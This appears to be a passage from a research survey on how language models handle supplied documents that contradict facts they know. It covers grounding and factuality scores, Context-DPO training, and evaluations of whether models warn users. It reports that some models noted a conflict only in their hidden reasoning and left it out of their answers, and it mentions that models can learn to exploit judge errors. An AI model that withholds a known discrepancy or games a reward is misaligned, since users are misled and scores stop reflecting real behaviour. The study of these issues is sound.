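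Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested what models do without such an instruction. They kept only questions that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer without a document. Then, with no system prompt, they gave the models a document supporting a wrong answer and asked for a short justification and an answer choice. The models mostly chose the document's answer, except on FaithEval, whose false claims were easier to resist. About a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. When the user doesn't choose a source, the choice depends on the model. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models.

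Sun and colleagues' task with two disagreeing passages comes close to this situation, although its prompt asks for an answer that reflects both passages. Two of the four options are right, and the score is an $F_1$. A model that picks just one of the right options has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, which gives an $F_1$ of 66.7. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. On average, it did no better than a model that always gives only one side.

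A developer could remove the ambiguity by adding an instruction to every request, but the right instruction depends on which of the leaflet's statements are wrong, and neither the developer nor the visitor knows that in advance. "Use only the leaflet" produces the wrong year, while "Ignore the leaflet" produces the right year but loses this season's opening hours, which the model has no other source for. The model can sometimes recognize which statements are wrong, but the visitor can learn this from the answer only if it mentions the discrepancy.

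The defender is right that "1899" and "1889" can each earn full marks when the task makes the source clear, and that a model can learn when to give each. The conflict remains when a question about the world comes with a document but no instruction about whether to trust it. An answer that gives both years and identifies the wrong one then still fails the grounding rule, and under the factuality rule it earns no more than "1889" alone.

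## What models learn when these scores become training signals

Developers can use a benchmark's scoring rule to train models as well as to evaluate them. Neither the grounding rule nor the factuality rule gives extra credit to an answer that flags an error in the source, so training on these scores could affect how often models flag errors.

### From a score to a training signal

Suppose a developer decides that "1899" is the right answer to the leaflet question. The simplest way to train a model on that decision is supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model the leaflet and the question and adjusts its parameters to make "1899" more likely. The training examples contain only good answers.

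A preference pair adds a bad answer for comparison. The developer labels "1899" as chosen and "1889" as rejected, and training makes "1899" more likely relative to "1889".

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so the developer doesn't have to write any. A program or judge model scores the answers, and training uses the scores as a reward, making high-scoring answers more likely. The judges in FACTS Grounding could in principle supply this reward.

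Training examples and preference pairs include an answer that flags the source's error only if someone has written one. Training with a reward doesn't require this, because the judge scores any such answer the model produces.

### Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues used ConFiQA to show how rarely models follow planted errors, then used the same kind of data to train models to follow them more often. Their method, Context-DPO, trains on preference pairs.

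In one example, a passage falsely states that Bobby Moore was an American citizen and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. A template turns each link in this false chain into a sentence, and the last sentence gives Komšić as the answer. These sentences form the chosen answer, which the researchers call "faithful". The rejected answer, which they call "stubborn", follows the true chain from Moore to Charles III.

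The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate model to predict rewards. It minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r_w}{r_l}\right), \qquad r_w = \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}, \qquad r_l = \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}$$

where

- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one;
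- $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after the passage and question;
- $p_0(y)$ is the probability from a fixed copy of the model, made before training;
- $\beta$ controls how far the model may move away from that copy;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The ratios $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. Both start at 1, so the initial loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Komšić answer and halves that of the Charles III answer, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$.

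Bi and colleagues trained four open models in this way. The results for ConFiQA's single-fact questions were:

| Model | Gave the planted answer, before → after | Gave the true answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 25.6% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 44.3% → 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 40.5% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 43.3% → 11.6% |

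A grounding benchmark would score this as a large improvement, but a benchmark like ClashEval would score it as a large loss because the models gave far fewer true answers.

Bi and colleagues summarise the gains as relative increases averaged over ConFiQA's three question sets, ranging from 35% for Llama 2 to 280% for Qwen2. These percentages depend heavily on each model's starting score. The reported 78% for Llama 3 also seems to be a mistake, since the published scores give about 99%.

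The effect carried over to other data. On Natural Questions, with answers swapped by the method of Longpre and colleagues, the four models gave the planted answer 89–98% of the time, up from 51–61%. They also became more likely to accept false facts when the prompt contained no passage and presented the facts as edits.

The rejected answers seem to have been essential. Fine-tuning the same models on the faithful answers alone raised the share of planted answers on single-fact questions by less than two points.

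Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on TruthfulQA to check for side effects. Scores changed little, and none fell by more than about 2.2 points. The researchers recommend making this kind of training standard. But TruthfulQA supplies no documents, so the test shows that the models could still recognise the truth when nothing contradicted it. It doesn't measure whether they would warn a user about a false document.

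### What this training might do to flags

In each Context-DPO pair, the chosen answer states the false chain as fact and the rejected answer states the true chain as fact. Neither mentions a conflict. The loss doesn't include answers that flag one, such as "The passage points to Komšić, but the head of state is Charles III", so the effect of Context-DPO on flagging can only be inferred.

Models trained this way probably flag errors in a passage less often. To flag an error, the model has to produce the true name after reading a passage that contradicts it, and training makes the true name less likely in that situation. But a flag also reports the passage's version, which training makes more likely. A model might learn only that its final answer should match the passage, and still mention the disagreement before giving it.

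A flag that names the truth counts as giving the true answer, so the published rates of true answers limit how common such flags can be. After training, Llama 2 gave the true answer in 3.3% of its responses to single-fact questions, so at most 3.3% contained such a flag. For the other three models, the limit is between 11% and 13%. Before training, the limits were between 26% and 44%, but nobody counted the flags within those responses, so training may have removed many of them or there may have been hardly any to remove.

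### Faithfulness-QA

*Context-DPO* reports the results of its training. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) offer a much larger set of planted errors for the same purpose in *Faithfulness-QA*, but they haven't yet trained a model on it. The dataset has 99,094 items, of which 79,275 are for training.

The construction automatically swaps names, much as Longpre and colleagues did, using passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA and a bank of 76,953 names. The substitute name then becomes the training target. In one passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette, so the target answer is "Kiyomori".

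The swaps can produce strange text. A passage about the actor David Soul has him born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. Another example's target answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage, as printed, still gives the Maldives. If that isn't a printing error, training on it would teach a model to give an answer that the passage doesn't support.

Ju and colleagues report that a random sample of 200 items passed every automated check, including whether the new name was present and the old one was gone. All 200 items came from SQuAD, so the sample provides no evidence about the TriviaQA half. An AI research agent ran the project and drafted the paper, and people supervised and checked the work.

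Ju and colleagues leave training experiments to future work. They suggest fine-tuning on the planted answers alone, which is close to the method that barely changed the models in the Context-DPO experiments. They also suggest supervising a model's attention, which might work better. Attention determines how much the model draws on each part of its input.

Each record contains the original and altered passages and both answers, so a developer could also use the dataset to train a model to flag the altered answer instead of following it silently. The developer would first need to check which true answers the model knows, because a model that never learned who saw the apparition can't recognize that Kiyomori is the wrong answer.

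### Pairs that favour the truth

Preference pairs can also train a model to resist a document. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, want models to rely on their own knowledge or the retrieved passages, whichever has the right answer, and to decline when neither does. They choose each pair according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. They test the first by asking the model the question several times without a document, and use GPT-4o to check the second.

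| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The true answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The true answer | Errors taken from the passages, "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The true answer | Wrong answers, "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and even the true answer |

The last row rejects the true answer because a model with no basis for it could only be guessing.

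If the model can give the tower's correct completion year without the leaflet, the leaflet question belongs in the second row, because the leaflet doesn't contain the year 1889. The chosen answer is then "1889", and the rejected answers are "1899" and "I don't know". Context-DPO would instead choose "1899" and reject "1889".

Shin and colleagues also measure how strongly the model's own knowledge disagrees with the passages and use the result to adjust the training, but none of the chosen answers mentions the disagreement. On the leaflet question, the model would learn to correct the date without alerting the user.

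### Training with and without ordinary documents

A model can learn to follow documents more closely from training data that contains no planted errors. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models on the same set of about 29,000 instructions and responses, one with relevant documents and one without.

When tested with documents, the versions trained on documents did better on average over 11 datasets, by about four to six points. The gap was larger on a dataset of counterfactual passages, where the passage's answer earns the point:

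| Base model | Trained without documents | Trained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

The training documents in this comparison contained no planted errors. Models that had learned to use them still followed false documents more often, presumably because following the document had always been worthwhile in training.

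Internal measurements fit this explanation. The version of Llama trained with documents paid most attention to the supplied text for 60.6% of the words and word fragments in its answers, compared with 23.6% for the other version. The version trained with documents also did worse when it had to answer without a document.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the training answers with false ones and had GPT-4o write a short, encyclopedia-style passage supporting each. Models trained with these passages forgot less of what they had known and learned fewer of the falsehoods than models trained on the false answers alone. This is modestly encouraging for Context-DPO and Faithfulness-QA, which also include the false passage during training, because a model may learn to repeat a passage's claims without learning them as facts.

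Lee and colleagues then tried to preserve both abilities. A single model trained on an even mix of the two kinds of example averaged 55.6, and a pair of specialised models averaged 56.7. That average excludes the counterfactual dataset. The paired system sent questions to the document-trained model whenever a document was available. This rule is sensible when documents are accurate, but it would send the leaflet question to the model more likely to follow the text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable documents throughout.

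In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal and colleagues found the reverse effect in ordinary instruction training, with models relying less on a conflicting document as training progressed. Developers may therefore change how a model handles erroneous sources without ever considering them, in a direction that depends on what else is in the training data.

### When factuality goes up

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite direction, examining whether a model that has been made more factual still follows its context. It tested five methods for improving factuality on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

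None of the five methods retrains the model. DoLa, CD and ICD compare two sets of word probabilities, for example from different layers of the model or from a larger and a smaller model, and favour words that are more probable in the more reliable set. ITI and TruthX shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with true answers.

The test of context used questions that require several steps, together with false "edits" in the prompt. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question is about the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, and the credited answer is German. These are the results for the smaller model, with ten worked examples in the prompt for the edited facts:

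| Method | TruthfulQA, no document | Edited facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% |

TruthX raised factuality the most but also caused the largest drop in accuracy on edited facts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, TruthX reduced that accuracy from 82.5% to 26.5%. In the same setting, each of the four methods tested reduced the larger model's accuracy from 86.3% to between 65% and 70%.

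Bi and colleagues conclude that greater factuality can come at the expense of faithfulness to context. ICD and TruthX fit that pattern. ITI fits less well because it lost almost 14 points on the edited facts without gaining anything on this TruthfulQA measure. DoLa did worse on this measure too, although it improved on another. Some of the damage may therefore come from disrupting how the model normally writes, which could hurt any multi-step task, rather than from increased reliance on memory.

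Unusually for this literature, the factuality study also quotes an answer in which the model flags an error in the context. The model said that the answer according to the context was German, but that this was incorrect and the official language was English. Bi and colleagues list this response among the outputs that are unfaithful to context because it didn't follow the format of the worked examples. They don't report how many such responses there were. If there were many, part of the measured loss of faithfulness would be warnings that a user might have welcomed.

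### Fewer errors of one kind, more of another

Making models follow documents more closely can also cause them to misread those documents. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, counted two kinds of error on passages that contradict what models learned in training: over-confidence errors, where the model keeps its own answer and ignores the passage, and incorrect-match errors, where it gives up its own answer but takes the wrong information from the passage.

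One study compared an ordinary model with the same model made to follow passages by two methods, neither of which involves training. One method uses the prompt, and the other changes how the model selects words.

| Dataset and method | Over-confidence errors | Incorrect-match errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, ordinary | 13.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% |
| MuSiQue, prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
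| MuSiQue, word selection | 7.3% | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| SQuAD, ordinary | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD, prompting | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| SQuAD, word selection | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

On average, over-confidence errors fell by about 6.4 points and incorrect-match errors rose by about 6.7. The word-selection method increased the model's total errors, even on a test that scores answers by whether they follow the passage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a model's own knowledge weakens its ability to evaluate what it reads. That is plausible, but error counts alone can't confirm it.

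Their own method has the model write down what it knows, find the parts of the passage that bear on those facts, and think about the differences before answering. With it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% on FaithEval, up from 63.3% with the passage alone. Without a passage it scored 7.6%, so the answer key evidently contains the planted answers. The procedure resembles the one that Chen, Qian and colleagues used to help Gemini reject false passages. After comparing a passage with its own knowledge, a model can follow either one, and in both cases the score doesn't measure whether the user learns of the conflict.

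### If the score is a reward

Reinforcement learning would use flagged answers directly in training. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a model answers the leaflet question eight times. Five answers silently repeat 1899, two flag the error, and one silently gives 1889. On a plain reading of the scoring prompts, each answer's reward would differ from the average as follows:

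| Kind of answer | Grounding reward | Factuality reward | Equal average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent following (5) | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Flagged answer (2) | −0.625 | +0.625 | 0 |
| Silent correction (1) | −0.625 | +0.625 | 0 |

Training on the grounding reward makes a model less likely to flag the source's error or silently correct it. Training on the factuality reward makes both more likely but rewards them equally, so the model doesn't learn to prefer flagging. Averaging the two rewards cancels the signal, and the model learns nothing from the question. These results are calculated from the scoring rules alone, so real training could turn out differently, particularly because judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

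Training on a grounding reward would probably not remove general warnings, since most of the original FACTS judges should accept them. A model that tends to warn users could therefore learn to keep the vague warnings but omit the information that would make them useful.

### Does the argument about guessing apply to flags?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring answers only for accuracy teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ points on average by guessing and 0 by declining, so guessing is never worse. Shin and colleagues likewise argue that hallucinations persist after initial training because of methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

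The argument applies fully to a model that is uncertain between the two years. Suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to 1889 and 0.3 to 1899. Answering "1889" has an expected accuracy score of 0.7, while giving both years and expressing uncertainty would probably score 0 under the SimpleQA prompt.

Penalizing wrong answers, the usual remedy for guessing, would further discourage the answer that gives both years. With the 9-point penalty that Wei and colleagues use as an example, "1889" has an expected score of $0.7 - 9 \times 0.3 = -2$, and "I don't know" scores 0. The answer that gives both years scores −9, because the judge would always mark it wrong. Training with this penalty would teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of mentioning a discrepancy that the visitor could easily have looked up.

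An accuracy score neither discourages nor encourages a model from confidently flagging an error in the source. The grounding rule penalizes the flag equally whether the model is 99% certain of the error or guessing, and rewarding honest uncertainty wouldn't change that.

### Do developers train towards these leaderboards?

The experiments with Context-DPO and with ordinary documents show that training can make open models follow false passages more often. Nearly all the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters. These experiments provide no evidence that commercial developers train their models to score well on grounding leaderboards.

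A leaderboard can influence developers who don't train on it, for instance if they release whichever version of a model scores best. With FACTS Grounding, how much this favours models that don't flag errors in their sources would depend on how many of the benchmark's documents contain relevant errors, and the effect may be slight. The effect would be much stronger with datasets of planted errors, because every item penalises flagging the error.

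The evidence about developers is limited and mixed. Thomson Reuters left out FaithEval's counterfactual questions, so its score gave the company no reason to reward answers that follow planted errors. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed false documents more than GPT-5.4 and Claude did. Google developed both Gemini and FACTS Grounding, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how Google trained Gemini.

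## Evaluations that record whether a model points out the discrepancy

The scoring rules described so far record whether a model answers 1899, 1889 or neither. A few evaluations also record whether the model tells the user that the document conflicts with something else. The most detailed is by Luo and colleagues, whose multiple-choice test showed that models mostly choose a false document's answer when nobody tells them which source to use. The researchers imagine a user who unknowingly supplies an erroneous document, and ask what a model would have to do to limit the harm.

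### Six behaviours

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads each response and marks six behaviours as present or absent.

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for | Marked when |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model produces what the user requested | Always |
| Conflict detection | It names a tension between the document's central claim and what it knows | Always |
| Proposing an alternative | It offers a concrete alternative | The model refuses |
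| Correction | It states that the central claim needs correcting and gives a better account | The model complies |
| Explicit attribution | A reader can tell the document's claims from the model's own | The model complies |
| Preserving reader agency | A reader has enough information to check or contest the central claim | The model complies |

Doubts about a minor detail don't count as conflict detection. To help the judge identify the central claim, the researchers give it the original question and the answer that the document supports, without telling it whether that answer is true.

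On a plain reading of these definitions, all five leaflet answers would count as complying, because each gives the visitor a year.

| Kind of answer | Conflict detection | Correction | Attribution | Reader agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent following | No | No | No | No |
| Attributed following | No | No | Yes | No |
| General caution | No | No | No | Yes? |
| Silent correction | No | No | No | No |
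| Flagged answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flagged answer finally does better than the other four. General caution might earn a mark for reader agency because, although the definition excludes mere hedging, it counts encouraging independent verification.

An answer that silently follows the source gets the same marks as one that silently corrects it, although the first gives the wrong year and the second gives the right one. None of the six behaviours is simply giving a true answer, so the marks can supplement a factuality score but can't replace it. Luo and colleagues don't combine the marks into a single number.

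### Checking that the models know the fact

Luo and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that models failed to flag an error because they did not know the right answer. They started with 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of advanced subjects. They used a language model to select questions with a wrong option that someone could plausibly mistake for the truth, which left 142. They then asked all five models in the study each question several times, without a document, and kept the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

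The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B.

This check is stricter than the ones in most benchmarks of planted errors, but picking the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it unaided. The models no longer had the list when they later worked with the documents on realistic tasks, so some failures to flag an error may be failures to recall the fact.

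### Writing the documents

For each question, a language model wrote two confident passages, one supporting the screened wrong option and the other supporting the correct one. The instructions for both were identical and didn't indicate which answer was correct, so they gave the model no reason to make the false claim sound less certain. Each passage was then rewritten as a casual social-media post, a short encyclopedia-style article and a formal research paper.

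One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. The false documents recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The casual version is a post with 428 reactions by an invented trauma surgeon. The encyclopedia-style version has numbered references, including one to a trauma manual.

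Each document comes with a user request. In the low-stakes version of this example, the user wants help expanding personal study notes. In the high-stakes version, the user wants to update an emergency department's protocol. Neither request mentions a possible error, and there is no system prompt, so any flag the model raises is unprompted.

### Noticing a conflict and not reporting it

The multiple-choice test was simpler, using only the encyclopedia-style documents and items from the benchmarks FaithEval and ConflictQA. The judge looked for a flag in the short justification given with each answer and, separately, in the reasoning trace, the working text that some models produce before their final answer.

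About a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict, and GPT-5.4 did so much more often than the other four models. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models pointed out the fewest conflicts in them.

Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning by default, so a user would never learn about many of these conflicts. Claude flagged the conflict far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a related gap for conflicts within the supplied text. Models showed internal signs of a latent awareness of such conflicts, but the seven models tested still resolved them poorly.

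Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can adopt the document's wrong answer. In silent adoption, which is more common, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still chooses the document's answer.

They describe silent adoption as a case where the model never detects the conflict, but their measurement only checks whether the justification flags it. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen often mentioned a conflict only in their reasoning, so in some of their silent adoptions the model had probably noticed the conflict and left it out of the justification.

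They also treat flagged adoption as a failure to act on what the model has noticed. It is a milder failure than silent adoption, because the user at least gets a warning. It may not always be a failure, because the prompt puts the false passage directly before the question. A model could reasonably take the question to be about the passage, choose the passage's answer, and add that the answer is wrong.

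For every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to give the true answer. An unconvincing document would make both flagging and a true answer more likely, so this doesn't show that flagging the conflict helped the model avoid the document's error.

### Realistic requests

When users asked for help with notes, leaflets or protocols, the models handled the false documents in different ways. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, and when it complied, it flagged the conflict less often than GPT-5.4.

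Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found only nine that gave the user nothing. About 60% of the refusals were over clinical accuracy, and some included a corrected draft of the text. The judge marks corrections only when the model complies, so a corrected draft in a refusal can't count as one. Two responses that give the user much the same help can therefore get different marks, depending on whether the judge considers the request fulfilled.

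Luo and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to comply less often and flag conflicts more often as the stakes rose. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude complied less often with high-stakes requests, and the models flagged conflicts about equally often at both levels of stakes. None of the five models matched the expected pattern on every comparison. Whether lower compliance is ideal is debatable, because a hospital may be better off with a corrected protocol and a clear warning than with a refusal.

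The models also distinguished the document's claims from their own less clearly when the document was more formal. This is unfortunate because readers are most likely to trust formal documents.

### Plausible errors get fewer flags

The most worrying result concerns how believable the false documents were. Luo and colleagues had the five models rate each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (claims that are scientifically impossible) to 3 (claims that agree with established knowledge). They averaged and rounded the ratings, then compared them with how the models had responded to high-stakes requests.

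Nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the error was most implausible, but only about 25% did when it was most plausible. All five models followed this trend, which resembles ClashEval's finding that older models adopted subtle errors more readily. Over the same range, compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, almost entirely because of Claude. The models therefore warned users least often about the errors that a person would probably miss.

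The decline has more than one possible explanation. A rating of 3 means that the models considered the document's content true after reading it. They had answered the underlying question correctly without the document, so it may have persuaded them. In that case, a missing flag is not a failure to disclose a known disagreement. However, Luo and colleagues saw cases where a model rated a document as fully plausible and still raised a conflict when a user asked it to work with the document.

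### Flags on correct documents

The passages written for the correct answers serve as a control because their central claim is true. Models flagged these passages much less often and complied with the requests much more often, so a general tendency to flag passages does not fully explain the flags on the false ones.

Models occasionally flagged documents that were meant to be correct. Some of these flags were presumably false alarms, but others may have been justified. Luo and colleagues suspect that the language model that wrote the documents sometimes introduced false or imprecise statements while elaborating a correct answer. A test that relies on generated documents can't measure false alarms precisely until someone has checked the documents.

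Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only five models, in single-exchange conversations, and that the plausibility ratings came from those models instead of experts. They can't say how much a system prompt would help. The judge is another weakness, because they report no comparison between its scores and human ones, and it comes from the same company as one of the five models.

### Asking for both answers

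In an earlier evaluation, *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked models about the conflict directly. They argue that a model should report both answers and let the user choose. They had a model write about 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects and treated the text as a record of what the model knew. They then made a conflicting version by swapping a name, date or number, or by replacing the subject with another from the same field.

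They set three tasks:

- **Detecting the conflict.** The model reads one version and says whether it conflicts with what it knows.
- **Locating it.** The model also gets a question and says whether the passage conflicts with what it knows about the answer. "Yes" is right only if the question concerns the altered part.
- **Giving both answers.** The model answers once from the passage and once from its own knowledge. Full credit requires both answers.

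The main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. With a plain prompt, it detected 14.4% of the altered passages, and it was almost always right when it reported a conflict. Prompting it to check the passage sentence by sentence raised detection to 72.8%, but 10.7% of the conflicts it reported were then false. If the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered passages, as its design implies, the model wrongly flagged about 9% of the unaltered ones. Those were the easiest passages to accept, because the model had written them itself.

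Locating the conflict was harder. The best standard prompt reached an $F_1$ of 0.62, and the researchers' own prompt did worse. On the last task, the model gave both answers 3.1% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.9% with the best prompt.

A reply that gives both 1899 and 1889 would earn full credit on this last task, even if the model added that it couldn't tell which was right. A grader using the SimpleQA prompt would probably mark the same reply incorrect. Wang and colleagues don't check whether the model's own answer is true. The expected answer is whatever the model says without the passage, so a model that wrongly remembered 1887 would earn full credit for giving 1899 and 1887.

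Their tasks also can't show whether a model would mention the conflict unprompted, because every prompt is either a question about a conflict or a request for both answers.

### When documents disagree with each other

If the visitor also has a guidebook that gives 1889, the conflict is visible in the documents themselves. FaithEval expects the single word "conflict" in such cases. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. They collected 458 search queries with their Google results, and expert annotators assigned each query to one of five categories.

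| Category | Queries | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the latest answer; mentioning older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source and give the reliable answer |

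A judge model decides whether a response follows the expected behaviour, and it agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. Separate scores record whether the response contains the right answer and what share of its factual sentences the search results support. The prompt for the support score is adapted from the one in FACTS Grounding.

The three scores can differ. With a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on had 96.2% of its sentences supported and gave the right answer 90.8% of the time, but it followed the expected behaviour only 68.3% of the time. When asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model replied that the season premiered on April 4, 2017, and that it was released on May 30, 2017, citing a page for each. Both sentences had a source and the reply included the right date, but it failed on behaviour because it also presented a false date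 as fact.

Under this scheme, a visitor with both the leaflet and the guidebook should simply get "1889". Cattan and colleagues allow a model to acknowledge outdated sources, but they don't mention a similar option for false ones. An answer that points out the leaflet's error might still pass, since it would make clear which date is right, but the expected behaviour gives a model no reason to include this.

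Leaving a source's errors unmentioned makes sense for a web search, because the user hasn't read the ten pages it returned and a list of their mistakes would be clutter. It makes less sense for a document the user supplied. A visitor with a misprinted leaflet, for example, will still have it after reading the answer and may rely on it again.

The misinformation category is also too small to support conclusions about false sources. Cattan and colleagues suggest that it is small because search engines keep most misinformation out of their top results. Their annotators would also have missed some misinformation, because a false claim that every result repeats creates no conflict between results.

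Telling the models which category applied raised adherence to the expected behaviour by 24 points on average. Having the models work out the category themselves helped less. When the prompt listed the categories, Gemini's adherence rose from 36.2% to 69.8% on conflicting opinions but fell from 78.4% to 71.0% on queries with no conflict. FaithEval found a similar drawback when its prompts mentioned possible conflicts.

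Newer models still often misidentify why sources conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the category of conflict correctly for 70.0% of 406 test queries, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model did worst on misinformation, although only four test queries were in that category. A model that mistakes a false source for one side of a legitimate debate would present the source's error as a reasonable opinion.

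### Scoring overconfident claims

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how far an answer ignores disagreement among its documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The main score, CS-C, is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A companion score measures the balance of the evidence. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, then CS-R is the average over all claims of

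$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Lower scores are better on both. The method rewards an answer for acknowledging a conflict because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a sentence that reports both sides can count as supported by all the documents.

Under these rules, "Construction finished in 1899" scores 1 on CS-C and ½ on CS-R, because one document supports it and one contradicts it. "Construction finished in 1889" gets the same scores. "The leaflet gives 1899 and the guidebook gives 1889" should get a perfect score of 0 on both.

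Adding "and the guidebook is right" would probably make the scores worse, because the leaflet contradicts that claim. The method therefore favours answers that report the disagreement neutrally over answers that resolve it. That works better for the contested questions in the researchers' model comparison, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, than for a misprint.

If the visitor has only the leaflet, the scores favor its incorrect date. "1899" gets a perfect 0 on both CS-C and CS-R because no document contradicts it. "1889" also gets 0 on CS-C, since no document supports it, but it gets the worst possible CS-R of 1. With a single document, CS-R is effectively a grounding score. Liu and colleagues designed the method for disagreement among documents, so this limits where it applies but isn't a design flaw.

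Asking for a balanced answer made little difference in these tests. On 100 questions with conflicting documents, GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-C (lower is better) was 0.513 with a standard prompt and 0.502 with the prompt that most strongly requested balance. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 0.539 to 0.558.

### Counting wrong answers without a warning

Another approach counts only the errors that reach the user without a warning. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) does this with questions about Wikidata facts. Each question comes with several versions of the supporting facts, including a correct version and one with a false answer. In one false version, Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*.

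Their system has the model write down what it knows, then state what the supplied facts say, what it knows itself, and whether the two agree, complement each other or conflict. A wrong short answer counts as unwarned if the model hasn't labelled the sources as conflicting. The baseline is a plain prompt that asks only for the answer.

| Result | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| False facts: unwarned wrong answers, plain prompt | 69.2% | 26.4% |
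| False facts: unwarned wrong answers, their system | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| False facts: conflict flagged | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Correct facts: conflict flagged | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The plain prompt leaves no room for a warning, so all of its wrong answers count as unwarned. The improvement comes partly from warnings and partly from fewer wrong answers. About half of Qwen's remaining wrong answers carried a warning, so the system was wrong on about 22% of the questions with false facts. Of the 58-point fall in unwarned errors, about 47 points therefore came from fewer wrong answers and 11 from warnings. For Llama, warnings contributed more (9 points) than fewer wrong answers (about 3.5 points).

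The measure treats a silent correction as a complete success, because it counts only wrong answers. A model could also bring its count to zero by flagging a conflict every time, so the flags on correct facts matter too. A flag on one correct set of facts in eight may be tolerable if false facts are common, but would be a nuisance if they are rare. Pham and Tran note that they examined only the output and didn't test whether people would read the warnings or act on them.

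### Volunteered and requested flags

The five evaluations differ in where the disagreement lies and in whether the model has to raise it unprompted.

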